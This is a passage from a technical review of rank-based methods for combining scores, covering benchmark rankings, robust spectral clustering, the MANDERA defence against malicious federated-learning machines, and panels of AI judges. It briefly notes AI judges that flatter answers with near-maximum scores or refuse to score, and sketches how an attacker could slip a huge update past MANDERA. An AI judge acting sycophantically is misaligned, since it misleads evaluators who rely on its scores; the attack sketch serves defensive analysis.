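Dividing by m + 1 gives each scored item r/(k + 1), its normalised rank among the scored items, and each unscored item 1/2. An evaluator can therefore apply the method by adding up normalised ranks and counting every missing entry as 0.5.

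Suppose a range check rejects J5's score of 4500 for Z. J5's remaining scores have normalised ranks of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and Z gets 0.5. Multiplying the totals by five makes them comparable with ordinary rank sums and gives 18.75, 15.5, 9.25 and 6.5. Y now leads Z by 2.75, compared with 1 when the false score stayed in the table and 5 in the correct matrix.

Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from four benchmark collections and measured how well each method's ranking matched its own ranking from the full data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items and −1 if they disagree on every pair. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, τ was more than 0.1 higher for their rank method than for ranking by the mean of the available scores. This shows that the rank method is more stable, but not that its ranking is more accurate. In practice, scores may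 not be missing at random. If the answers a judge refuses to score are mostly the worst ones, counting each refusal as 0.5 overrates them.

### Rank sum, median rank and pairwise majority

Normal scores give extreme entries more influence than plain ranks do, but the difference hardly matters in short lists. For four items, the normal scores are −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84, which are almost as evenly spaced as plain ranks. With 20 items, the step from second place to first is three times as large as a step in the middle.

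An evaluator can combine the ranks using the rank sum, the median rank or pairwise majority. Pairwise majority ignores positions and puts one item above another if most raters do.

J5's 4500 leaves Y only just ahead of Z by rank sum, but the median ranks are still 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four of the five judges still put Y above Z. The false zero for W made X the winner by rank sum but not by median rank. It would not change the majority result either, because three of the five judges would still put W above X. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, recommends median rank or majority vote for combining AI judges.

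The median rank discards a lot of information, though. With an odd number of raters and no ties within rows, it can take only as many values as there are items, so similar items often share one. Pairwise majority can fail to produce an order at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a logic test, *Formal Logic*, in which accuracy, speed and output length act as three raters of older models:

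| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. Majority comparisons therefore give no consistent winner, and the models also tie on rank sum, with 6 each.

Such cycles are most common when the raters measure different things. Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of models and measures on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test. The majority always produced a consistent order with three measures of accuracy, but did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

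If there is a cycle, the evaluator can look for an item that still beats every other. If none exists, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments, 40 gave a consistent order and another 21 had a clear winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest group was smaller than the full set of models.

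### How other items change the result

An item's rank from one rater is one plus the number of items that rater scored below it. Without ties, its rank sum therefore equals the number of raters plus its total number of pairwise wins. Those wins are counted against all the other items, so the comparison of W and X also depends on how raters scored the items other than W and X.

Suppose three raters put W above X and two put X above W. W's rank sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and X's is 7, so W wins. Now add an item C. The three raters order the items W, X, C, and the other two order them X, C, W. No rater has changed their mind about W and X. But all five put X above C, while only three put W above C, so X gains five points, W gains three, and X now leads by 12 to 11.

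Pairwise majority still puts W above X, by three raters to two. The median rank also keeps W first here, but it can reverse the order after other additions.

On real score tables, adding a model can reverse the average-rank order of two models already there. In an example from *Beyond Arrow*, average rank over accuracy, speed and output length put Claude 3 Opus third among 15 models on a history test, two places above GPT-3.5. Adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus below GPT-3.5. The new model was less accurate than all the others, but its speed fell between those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, so of the two it lowered only Claude 3 Opus in the speed ranking. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

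*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem to benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only rankings can always produce a ranking that meets three conditions: it follows any unanimous agreement among the tasks, no single task decides everything, and the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two. The rank sum breaks the last condition. Pairwise majority meets all three but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

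Evaluators should choose the set of items to rank before they see the results, or report rankings for more than one set. *CLewR* (2026), a study of training methods for machine translation, ranks the same results twice, once with all model configurations together and once with each method only against its own variants. Comparisons over time are harder because adding or removing a single candidate can change every system's Borda score, as *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) warns. Someone who controls the list of candidates could also add some deliberately to change the scores.

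### Testing the differences

The Friedman test shows whether the items differ at all. It uses ranks within each rater's row and measures how far the rank sums lie from their expected value. With n raters, m items and rank sums R₁, …, Rₘ, the statistic is

S = 12/(nm(m + 1)) × Σ (Rᵢ − n(m + 1)/2)².

If each judge's order is random and independent of the others, S approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The correct matrix has rank sums of 19, 16, 10 and 5, so S = 14.04 and p is about 0.003. With the parsing error, S falls to 8.28 and p rises to about 0.04. The approximation is rough with five judges, so the evaluator can instead shuffle each judge's ranks many times and count how often S is at least as large as the observed value. Judges that share a bias can make p too small under either method.

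A significant result does not show which items differ, so researchers often compare the items' mean ranks to find out. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that this test has the same weakness as the rank sum. They construct two algorithms, A and B, that each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin. Testing the pair alone gives p = 1. When three other algorithms are added, the mean ranks of A and B become 2 and 3.5, and the difference becomes significant. Two of the added algorithms beat A on all 20 datasets but beat B on only 10.

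Including other items in the ranking can also hide a real difference between two items. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a sign test detected 94% of the time that algorithm B was better than algorithm A. With three much stronger algorithms in the table, the mean-ranks test detected this only 4.6% of the time. They also compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes on real data from 54 datasets, using ten tables that each included a different pair of other classifiers. The difference was significant in seven tables and not in the other three.

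Their remedy is to test each pair separately with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and to correct for the number of pairs. They generally prefer the signed-rank test because it is more powerful. For a score matrix, however, the signed-rank test requires raters to share a common scale, because it ranks the sizes of their differences against each other. J3 scores W only 0.9 points above X, the smallest difference of any judge. If J3's scores were converted to a hundred-point scale, the difference would be 9 points, the second largest.

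The sign test avoids this but needs more raters. With five judges, even a unanimous preference gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625.

### What ranking discards

Ranks contain no information about absolute quality. The answer with the best rank sum may only be the best of four bad ones, so deciding whether a system is good enough to release also requires the raw scores.

Ranking also discards the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the three raters who prefer W put it one point above X, while the other two put X ahead by 30. W wins the rank sum by 8 to 7, but X's mean score is 11.4 points higher. If the scores are honest and on the same scale, the mean is the better guide because it reflects those two raters' strong preference for X. If the 30-point gaps come from careless raters, the rank sum is better.

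Ranking also turns near-ties into differences of a full position. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured how uncertain positions are on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by recalculating the ranking on random resamples of the data. The top three models came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the resamples. The interval that covered at least 80% of the resamples ran from position 1 to 6 for each of the top two models, and from 5 to 21 for two models tied at positions 9 and 10.

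Rounding scores to their real precision before ranking turns many near-ties into ties, but two close scores can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

### Ranks in benchmark tables

Benchmark tables, where the tasks are the raters and the models are the items, provide evidence of how much the choice of rule matters in practice.

Sometimes the choice makes no difference. *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well language models build data dashboards, compared average win rates with two statistical models of pairwise preference, and all three methods put the eight language models in the same order. One of the statistical models was Bradley–Terry, which gives each competitor a strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the pair's combined strength. *RankJudge* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry order matches a simple count of wins when the table is complete. In *Benchmarking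 EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), average rank and average accuracy also gave similar results, but the order of the models depended heavily on which datasets were in the table.

The choice of which scores to rank together matters more when tasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt studied eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Without ties, win rate gives the same order as the rank sum. They took the top 20% of models on each benchmark and searched the rest for models that would most change this group's order if added. On more than half the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the largest possible distance. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6.

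These are worst cases, and seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models. The top 20% on those benchmarks was about five models, so a move of two places already counts as half the distance.

Mean scores have a different weakness, because they depend on how far apart the models score on each task. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected ranks. J3's shorter scale has the same effect. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst combination of such changes reversed 54% of all pairs of models in the mean-score ranking. When at least half of each task's answers stayed intact, the worst combination still reversed 13%.

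Ranks can also make a benchmark harder to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it in first place. They assumed that the model would then score perfectly on those tasks and no worse on the others. The table gives the median over all models:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
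|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

When models are ranked by mean score, a few very large gains can make up for many ordinary results. Win rate limits how much a model can gain from each task, so the model must improve on more tasks. Win rate's advantage is smaller for models that are already close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place by improving on five tasks or fewer under the mean, compared with 0.49% under win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

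Even so, Stanford's HELM, a prominent benchmark project, has moved away from ranks. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM first used mean win rate because its tests had different scales. In 2025 its new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead, because win rates depend on which models are in the table and change a lot with small differences in scores. HELM Arabic also reports mean scores. Using mean scores makes sense if the scores share a scale and the operators can check the data themselves.

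### When to reject, clip or trim scores instead

Other remedies keep the sizes of the gaps. The table applies three of them to the matrix with the parsing error. Clipping lowers any score above the permitted maximum of 100 to 100. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest score for each item and averages the rest.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after rejecting 4500 | 63.4 | 59.2 | 49.1 | 37.0 |
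| Mean after clipping | 63.4 | 59.2 | 49.1 | 49.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.3 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 47.3 |
| Rank sum within rows | 18 | 15 | 9 | 8 |

A range check is the best choice for an impossible value like this one because it removes the false score and leaves the genuine scores unchanged. Clipping keeps part of the error, which here is enough to put Z above Y. Clipping suits data in which extreme values are real but noisy, so that a very high score is still evidence of a good item.

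Trimming can deal with errors that a range check misses if the raters share a scale. In the table above, J3 always gives the lowest score, so the trimmed mean always excludes its scores. Once J3's scores are multiplied by ten, J3 counts again, and the trimmed means are 79, 74, 61 and 54.

On this common scale, trimming also handles the false zero better than the rank sum does. If the parser records J5's score for W as 0 in the otherwise correct matrix, W's trimmed mean is still 79 and X's is 74, so W stays first. With five raters, trimming one score from each end protects against only one extreme error per item in each direction.

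Ranking within rows is most useful when the evaluator does not know how the raters' scales relate. Multiplying J3's scores by ten worked only because the evaluator knew J3 used a ten-point scale. If one judge bunches its scores between 70 and 80 and another spreads them from 0 to 100, there may be no simple conversion, and a mean or trimmed mean would give the second judge more influence.

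## Finding groups and outlying contributors in a ranked matrix

Rank sums compare items, but an evaluator may also want to know whether the raters fall into groups that judge differently, or whether some are sending false data. To find out, the evaluator has to look for patterns across the whole matrix, and extreme entries can hide these patterns.

Spectral clustering, a standard way to find groups, starts from a symmetric table in which entry (i, j) measures the link between contributors i and j. Each eigenvector has one number per contributor, and the size of its eigenvalue measures how strong that pattern is in the table. If links within two groups are stronger than links between them, one of the leading eigenvectors is positive for one group and negative for the other.

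One extreme entry can make the leading eigenvectors useless for finding groups. If one link has the value 1,000,000 and all the others are near 1, the two eigenvalues largest in absolute value are close to 1,000,000 and −1,000,000. Their eigenvectors are almost zero except at the two contributors who share that link.

### Pass to ranks

Cape, Yu and Liao (2024), in *Robust spectral clustering with rank statistics*, study a remedy called "pass to ranks". For n contributors and K groups, it works as follows:

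1. Rank all N = n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal in one list, and divide each rank by N + 1.
2. Copy these normalised ranks to the matching places below the diagonal, and set the diagonal to zero.
3. Compute the K eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
4. Treat each contributor's K numbers as a point, and group the points with k-means. This algorithm looks for K centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre.

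The theory assumes a block model, in which each contributor belongs to one of K hidden groups and each link is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the groups of the two contributors. These can be any continuous distributions.

Ordinary spectral clustering works when the observed links are close to their expected values, because the matrix of expected values shows the groups clearly. But heavy-tailed links may have no expected value. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no mean, and the average of a thousand draws from it is as spread out as a single draw. Normalised ranks lie between 0 and 1, so their expected values always exist.

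Suppose there are two equal groups. Links have a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, centred at 2 within a group and at 1 between groups. A within-group link is then higher than a between-group link with probability 0.65. About half of all links are of each kind, so the expected normalised rank is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.57 for a within-group link and 0.43 for a between-group link. In general, if a within-group link is higher than a between-group link with probability P, K equal groups of this kind produce eigenvalues of about (n/K)(P − 1/2).

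### What the theorems guarantee

The observed ranks also contain noise, defined as their deviation from their expected values. Standard results on noisy matrices require independent entries, but ranks depend on each other. Cape and colleagues therefore bound the sum of the fourth powers of the noise matrix's eigenvalues. On average this sum is at most 66K²n² + 2n³, so if K is at most √n, the largest noise eigenvalue is of order n^(3/4) or less. The eigenvalues that separate a fixed number of balanced groups grow in proportion to n, so in a large matrix they exceed the noise eigenvalues.

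The main theorem bounds the share of contributors placed in the wrong group. If the groups have similar sizes and their expected ranks are well separated, this share is at most a constant times K²/n^(1−ν) with probability at least 1 − n^(−ν), for any ν between 0 and 1/4. The bound grows roughly as K²/n, so twice as many groups require about four times as many contributors to keep the same bound.

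Another theorem shows that, as the table grows, the point for any single contributor chosen in advance converges to the centre of the correct group. Neither theorem guarantees that all contributors are placed in the right group simultaneously. Cape and colleagues also use Hajek's theory of simple linear rank statistics to show that each contributor's point is approximately normally distributed around its group's centre.

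The theorems guarantee little about tables of a particular size, because the constant in the error bound is unspecified and, with n = 1,000, the guaranteed probability is below 0.83 for every permitted ν. Simulations are better evidence for tables of this size.

### Simulations and brain scans

In one simulation, Cape and colleagues generated links among 1,000 contributors in two equal groups. The link values had a mean of 2 within groups and 1 between them, with a standard deviation of 3. For a random 1% of the links, the standard deviation was 100 times larger. None of the eigenvectors they inspected from the raw matrix showed the groups. After ranking, the signs of the second eigenvector separated the groups perfectly.

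A rough calculation explains the difference. Independent noise with standard deviation σ produces eigenvalues of up to about 2σ√n, and a group pattern with a larger eigenvalue is easy to see.

| | Eigenvalue of the group pattern | Largest noise eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Raw links, no contamination | 500 | 190 |
| Raw links, 1% contaminated | 500 | 1,900 |
| Ranks, no contamination | 47 | 18 |
| Ranks, 1% contaminated | 46 | 18 |

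Contamination makes the noise in the raw table ten times larger but hardly changes the ranked table. On clean data, the pattern is about 2.6 times as strong as the noise in both tables, so ranking does almost no harm here.

Cape and colleagues prove that an analyst can estimate the number of groups by counting the eigenvalues above a threshold slightly higher than 4n^(3/4). This threshold is too cautious for the same example. With n = 1,000 it is more than 711, but the largest eigenvalue of the ranked table is only about 500, so the count is zero. They report that a threshold of 1.001√n often works in practice. Here it is 31.7, which lies between the eigenvalues due to noise and those due to the group pattern, so the count is two, the correct number of groups.

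Ranking also worked when all the data were heavy-tailed. In a table of 400 contributors, the links within one group had no finite mean, those between groups had infinite variance, and those within the other group had a finite variance but no higher moments. The eigenvectors of the ranked table separated the groups perfectly, while those of the raw table were useless. In another test, Cape and colleagues replaced 1% of the entries in a normal table of 1,800 contributors with Cauchy draws. After ranking, the corrupted table's eigenvectors stayed close to those of the clean table.

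The raw data can work better than ranks for finding groups when contamination is mild and the groups are far apart. Once nearly every within-group link is higher than every between-group link, moving the groups further apart no longer changes the ranks, but it still strengthens the pattern in the raw data. In a simulation with varying amounts of contamination, neither method was always better, but ranks did better when contamination was frequent or extreme.

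Cape and colleagues also tested the method on 113 brain scans from 57 people. Each scan gives a table of connection strengths between about 1,200 small regions. The strengths are very uneven, with a typical median of 102 and a maximum of 18,267. The task was to sort the regions by hemisphere and by grey or white matter without using those labels. Ranking improved agreement with the labels, although agreement was low with or without it. After ranking, a standard selection rule kept fewer eigenvectors in 75 of the 113 scans and the same number in 23.

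Ranking can reveal groups even when their links have the same mean. In one example, the distributions are skewed and all have a mean of 1. The raw expected values are therefore the same for both groups, but the expected ranks differ slightly because the distributions have different shapes. If all the distributions are instead symmetric around the same centre, every expected rank is 0.5, so this method cannot detect groups that differ only in how much their links vary.

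### When one contributor controls a whole row

The simulations scatter the bad entries at random, as the block model's independence assumption requires. A dishonest contributor can instead choose a whole row.

Suppose m of the n = 1,000 contributors in the table control all their own links. They agree on a random half of the other contributors and give that half extremely high links and the rest extremely low ones. Each false entry then has a normalised rank about 0.5 above or below the middle, and the resulting pattern has an eigenvalue of about 0.5√(mn). With one attacker the eigenvalue is 16, which is below the noise. With nine it is 47, slightly more than the 46 of the real groups, so the second eigenvector shows the attackers' pattern instead of the groups.

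Nine rows contain 1.8% of the links. If the same share of links were bad but scattered at random, the eigenvalue of the real groups would fall by only about 4%. Ranking limits the size of each false entry, but many small effects can still add up when someone coordinates them.

### From symmetric tables to score matrices

A score matrix is not symmetric, because its rows are raters and its columns are items. Cape and colleagues suggest ranking all its entries together and using singular vectors, the counterpart of eigenvectors for rectangular matrices. Their first trials were promising, but they have no theorem for this case. Ranking the entries together also requires the raters to use the same scale. The theory also does not cover yes-or-no votes, because they produce too many ties.

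An evaluator could build a symmetric table from the correlations between raters, but the theorems would not apply to it. Its entries are not independent, because J1's scores affect every correlation that involves J1.

Dependence between the raters' scores can also create misleading patterns. Suppose some items are so unclear that each judge scores them either very high or very low at random. The judges do not agree, but their ranks are far from the middle on the same items. *Spectra of high-dimensional Spearman correlation matrices under scale-mixture dependence* (2026) derives the distribution of the eigenvalues of rank correlations in a setting of this kind. This distribution depends on how the shared scale varies, and the eigenvalues are more spread out than they would be for independent scores. An evaluator who uses a threshold meant for independent scores could therefore find groups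 of judges that do not exist.

*K-Midranks* (Goldstein and Wiroonsri, 2026) works directly with rectangular tables, ranking the entries within each column and then applying a version of k-means to the rows of ranks. If the rows are raters, this groups raters whose scores have similar ranks on the same items.

They also prove a limit on how many rows can be misplaced when some rows are entirely false. In their benchmark, two equal groups differ in every column, there is no noise, and the method must split the rows into equal halves. Someone who alters a share of the rows can then misplace at most roughly that share. For example, altering 10% of the rows can change whether two rows are grouped together for about 18% of pairs. Changing this for half the pairs requires altering almost half the rows. This is a best case, because real groups overlap and have unknown sizes.

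Their simulations also show that heavy tails alone do not justify ranking. With Cauchy noise and three or more equal groups, one of their two versions was the most accurate method in all 14 settings. But ordinary k-means on the raw data usually did better under Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but has finite variance. With normal data and nine poorly separated groups, their better version placed 53% of the rows correctly and k-means placed 67%.

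### MANDERA: finding dishonest machines

In federated learning, each machine trains a shared model on its own data and sends only its updates to a central server. The server needs to exclude machines that send malicious updates, but raw updates are hard to compare because parameters have very different scales. In one network that Zhu and colleagues studied in *MANDERA*, the scales ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, so a few parameters would dominate any measure of distance between machines.

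Their method, also called MANDERA, takes four steps:

1. Rank the machines within each column of the matrix of updates, which means separately for each parameter.
2. For each machine, compute the mean and standard deviation of its ranks over all columns.
3. Use k-means to split the machines into two groups according to these two numbers.
4. Treat the larger group as honest and average its original updates.

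Because it uses the standard deviation, MANDERA can find machines that are merely erratic, which pass to ranks can miss. Zhu and colleagues tested it against four attacks:

| Attack | What each dishonest machine sends |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | The honest average plus a lot of random noise |
| Sign flipping | The honest average multiplied by −3 |
| Zero gradient | A negative multiple of the honest average that makes all the updates add up to zero |
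| Mean shift | The honest average minus a small multiple of the honest standard deviation |

Suppose 30 of 100 machines are dishonest. In a Gaussian attack with very wide noise, they usually rank near the top or bottom of each column. Their mean rank is still about 50, but their ranks have a standard deviation of about 43, compared with 20 for honest machines.

The mean-shift attack is designed to be hard to notice. With 30 attackers, the default shift is only 0.52 standard deviations of the honest values, so the false values lie well inside the honest range. But all the attackers send the same value, which puts them near rank 36 or 37 in almost every column. The standard deviation of their ranks is at most about 4, compared with about 32 for honest machines.

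The theory assumes that the columns are independent, so that the mean and standard deviation of each machine's ranks converge to fixed values as the number of parameters grows. Honest machines share one pair of values and dishonest machines share another. MANDERA can separate the two groups unless both values match. For mean shift, the proof assumes a shift so large that every false value lies below all the honest ones. The attack in the experiments does not meet this assumption, but the low standard deviation of the attackers' ranks still distinguishes them from honest machines.

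### Detection results

Zhu and colleagues trained small image classifiers of about 30,000 parameters on 100 machines, of which 5 to 30 were dishonest. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly when 30 machines were dishonest. Without any attack, the percentage was 55.8%.

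| Defence | Gaussian | Zero gradient | Sign flipping | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each parameter | 55.2 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 50.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.3 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 52.3 |
| Krum | 46.8 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Bulyan | 55.2 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| MANDERA | 55.7 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

Krum excludes updates that are far from the rest, and Bulyan looks for a set of updates that agree with each other. Both received the true number of dishonest machines as an input, which MANDERA does not need.

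The median does badly against two of the attacks even though 30% is well below its breakdown point. Its error is limited at each step, but the attackers push against the honest update every time, so the damage accumulates unless they are excluded.

On MNIST, MANDERA found almost all the dishonest machines in every test and rarely flagged honest ones, except under sign flipping with few attackers. That attack multiplies the honest machines' average by −3, but late in training the average is close to zero, so the attackers are hard to distinguish. Excluding a few honest machines did little harm to the final model.

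K-means with two groups always returns two groups, so MANDERA excludes some machines even when all of them are honest. Every attack test had at least five dishonest machines, so the tests do not measure how much harm this does when there are none.

MANDERA took 0.64 seconds per aggregation step, about half as long as Krum but 65 times as long as the median. Compressed updates, like those in the Covenant run, are also a problem, because if most machines send nothing for a given parameter, they tie and their ranks carry little information.

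### Honest machines with different data

The theory also assumes that all honest machines have similar data. To test this, Zhu and colleagues used QMNIST, a version of MNIST that records who wrote each digit, and gave each machine digits from about five writers. Accuracy with MANDERA stayed between 97.6% and 98.2%, compared with 98.1% without an attack. The mean ranks were more spread out than before, but the standard deviations still separated the groups.

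This test is mild because different people still write the same ten digits. If a few hospitals in a shared medical project treat mostly children, their honest updates could differ from the others on many parameters. MANDERA might then exclude those hospitals, and the model would lose the data it most needs about children.

In the matrix with the parsing error, for example, J3 scores on a ten-point scale, so it has rank 1 in every column and its ranks have a standard deviation of 0. The other four judges have mean ranks between 3 and 4. MANDERA would therefore exclude J3, an honest judge, and keep J5, whose row contains the false 4500. Averaging the remaining scores would put Z first with 1,160.5, compared with 77 for W.

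Small correlations between parameters can also make honest machines look different. Zhu and colleagues tested 100,000 random pairs of columns and found almost no sign of correlation, but a test on 100 machines cannot detect a correlation as small as 0.01. If the ranks in different columns had that average correlation, the standard deviation of honest machines' mean ranks over 29,132 parameters would be about 17 times what it would be under independence.

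### Attackers who imitate honest ranks

An attacker who knows the method can try to match the honest mean and standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues note that in a Gaussian attack, the two groups would be indistinguishable if the false noise had the same variance as the honest noise. That attack would also be nearly harmless, because the false updates would look like honest ones. More generally, Zhu and colleagues argue that attackers have to weaken their attacks to avoid detection or design more sophisticated ones.

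But a more sophisticated attack can still be strong. Suppose a dishonest machine computes an honest update and then replaces the value for one parameter with 1,000,000. In a network with 29,132 parameters and 100 machines, this changes the machine's mean rank by at most 99/29,132, or about 0.003. If the machine looked honest before, it almost certainly still does. The server then averages the original updates of the accepted machines, so if it accepts all 100, the average for that parameter moves by about 10,000.

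MANDERA uses ranks to choose which machines' updates to accept but not to combine those updates, so it does not limit the influence of a machine that passes the test. The server could fix this by taking the median or trimmed mean of the accepted updates. Zhu and colleagues also suggest combining MANDERA with robust estimation.

MANDERA also requires an honest majority. If dishonest machines form the larger group, it accepts them and excludes the honest ones. Recovering good items when most raters are dishonest requires some independent source of trust.

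### A rank-based loss that keeps magnitudes

An evaluator who needs to know how much items differ can fit a model to the scores and rank its errors instead of ranking the scores. *Robust High-Dimensional Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for tables that a few underlying patterns can explain. In the simplest such table, each score is the rater's scale multiplied by the item's quality, so the model can represent J3's scores, which are roughly a tenth of the other judges', without converting them first.

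The usual method chooses a fitted table that minimises the sum of squared residuals (the differences between observed and fitted scores) plus a penalty on the table's nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and penalising it favours tables with few patterns. Because the residuals are squared, a score of 4500 pulls the fit towards itself in proportion to its very large residual.

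Cui and colleagues replace the squared loss with a Wilcoxon-type loss. The standard form adds up |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all pairs of residuals. The influence of residual eᵢ on the fit, measured by the derivative of the loss, is the number of residuals below it minus the number above it. This equals 2Rᵢ − N − 1, where Rᵢ is its rank among N residuals. In a table of 20 scores, the influence of any one score is therefore at most 19 in magnitude, whether the score is 45 points too high or 4,455. The fitted scores remain on the original scale, so the difference between two items can still be read in points.

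This also makes it easier to choose the strength of the penalty, which normally depends on the unknown size of the noise. At the true table, the pulls depend only on the ranks of the errors. If the errors are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so an analyst can find a suitable strength by simulation. Cui and colleagues prove error bounds without assuming light-tailed errors, and report that the method performs especially well when errors are heavy-tailed or skewed. But the fit, unlike the ranks of the scores, changes if a rater stretches part of the scale.

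These results concern random errors. *Adversarial Robust Low Rank Matrix Estimation* (2020) addresses adversarial corruption using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. For a related regression problem in which only a few variables matter, its error bound contains the term (o/n)√log(n/o), where o of the n observations are corrupted. Up to a constant factor, this term is about 0.02 when 1% of observations are corrupted and 0.15 when 10% are. Collecting more data does not reduce it if the corrupted share stays the same.

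## Combining scores from a panel of AI judges

The methods above compare dozens or hundreds of rows. A panel usually has only three to five AI judges, because each judge has to read every answer. One failed judge can change an item's score considerably, and there are few others to compare it with.

### From one judge to three

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time and the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models. They used Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took a majority vote on whether an answer was correct, and the mean for scores from 1 to 5, where three judges often have no majority.

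On three question-answering datasets, the panel's agreement with human evaluators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The panel also cost seven to eight times less. But part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset to 0.725. The panel beat its best member by at most 0.014, and on the third dataset one member, Haiku, did slightly better alone.

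A panel of judges from different model families also reduces the effect of each judge's bias toward models from its own family. When GPT-4 was the only judge, another version of GPT-4 ranked second, but human voters had ranked it fourth.

Later evaluations combine the scores in different ways. *DLawBench* takes the median of three judges, which limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge. If a judge comes from the same vendor as the model under test, it excludes that judge and averages the other two scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used the mean of three judges to score ten models on 300 patient records. Its judges agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage.

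### How a single judge fails

Acharya and colleagues describe four failures that are worse than ordinary imprecision:

| Failure | What the panel receives |
|---|---|
| Malformed output or refusal | Zero on every attribute |
| Sycophancy | Near-maximum scores for every answer |
| Confusion between attributes | A reasonable score on one attribute and a wildly wrong one on another |
| Parsing error | A value outside the scale |

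How often judges produce malformed output depends on the dataset. The smallest judge's 33% failure rate comes from just 100 multilingual prompts in HelpSteer 3, a dataset of rated model answers. On the similar HelpSteer 2, no judge failed more than 2.4% of the time, and on the UltraFeedback dataset, none of the 13 judges failed. For the other failures, Acharya and colleagues inserted false scores themselves.

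### Three ways to combine score vectors

A judge that scores several attributes produces a vector, such as 3 for correctness and 2 for coherence. The mean and the coordinate-wise median treat each attribute separately. The geometric median, which Acharya and colleagues recommend, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' vectors. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly averaging the vectors, weighting each by one divided by its distance from the current estimate. A judge whose vector is far from the others therefore gets little weight on every attribute.

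Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 on both correctness and coherence, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two judges give it (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a third, faulty judge gives it (0, 4).

| | Correctness | Coherence | Distance from (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.97 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.05 | 2.56 | 0.45 |

The coordinate-wise median is at the edge of the honest range on both attributes, because the third judge affects it only by scoring lowest on one and highest on the other. With only one attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

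The geometric median comes with a guarantee that does not depend on probability. If a share of at least 1 − a of the judges lie within a distance r of the truth, and a is below one half, the geometric median lies within

r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a)

of the truth, wherever the other judges are. With two good judges out of three, a = 1/3 and the limit is 1.15r. A similar limit for the coordinate-wise median follows from the fact that it lies between the two good scores on every attribute. Its squared error is then at most the sum of their squared errors, so it lies within √2 r, or 1.41r.

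Acharya and colleagues then add a model of the honest judges. Let σ be the size of their noise, d the number of attributes, N the number of judges and α the contamination fraction. For any β > 0 with α + β < 1/2, the error of the geometric median is at most

(1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) × σ(C₁√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c))

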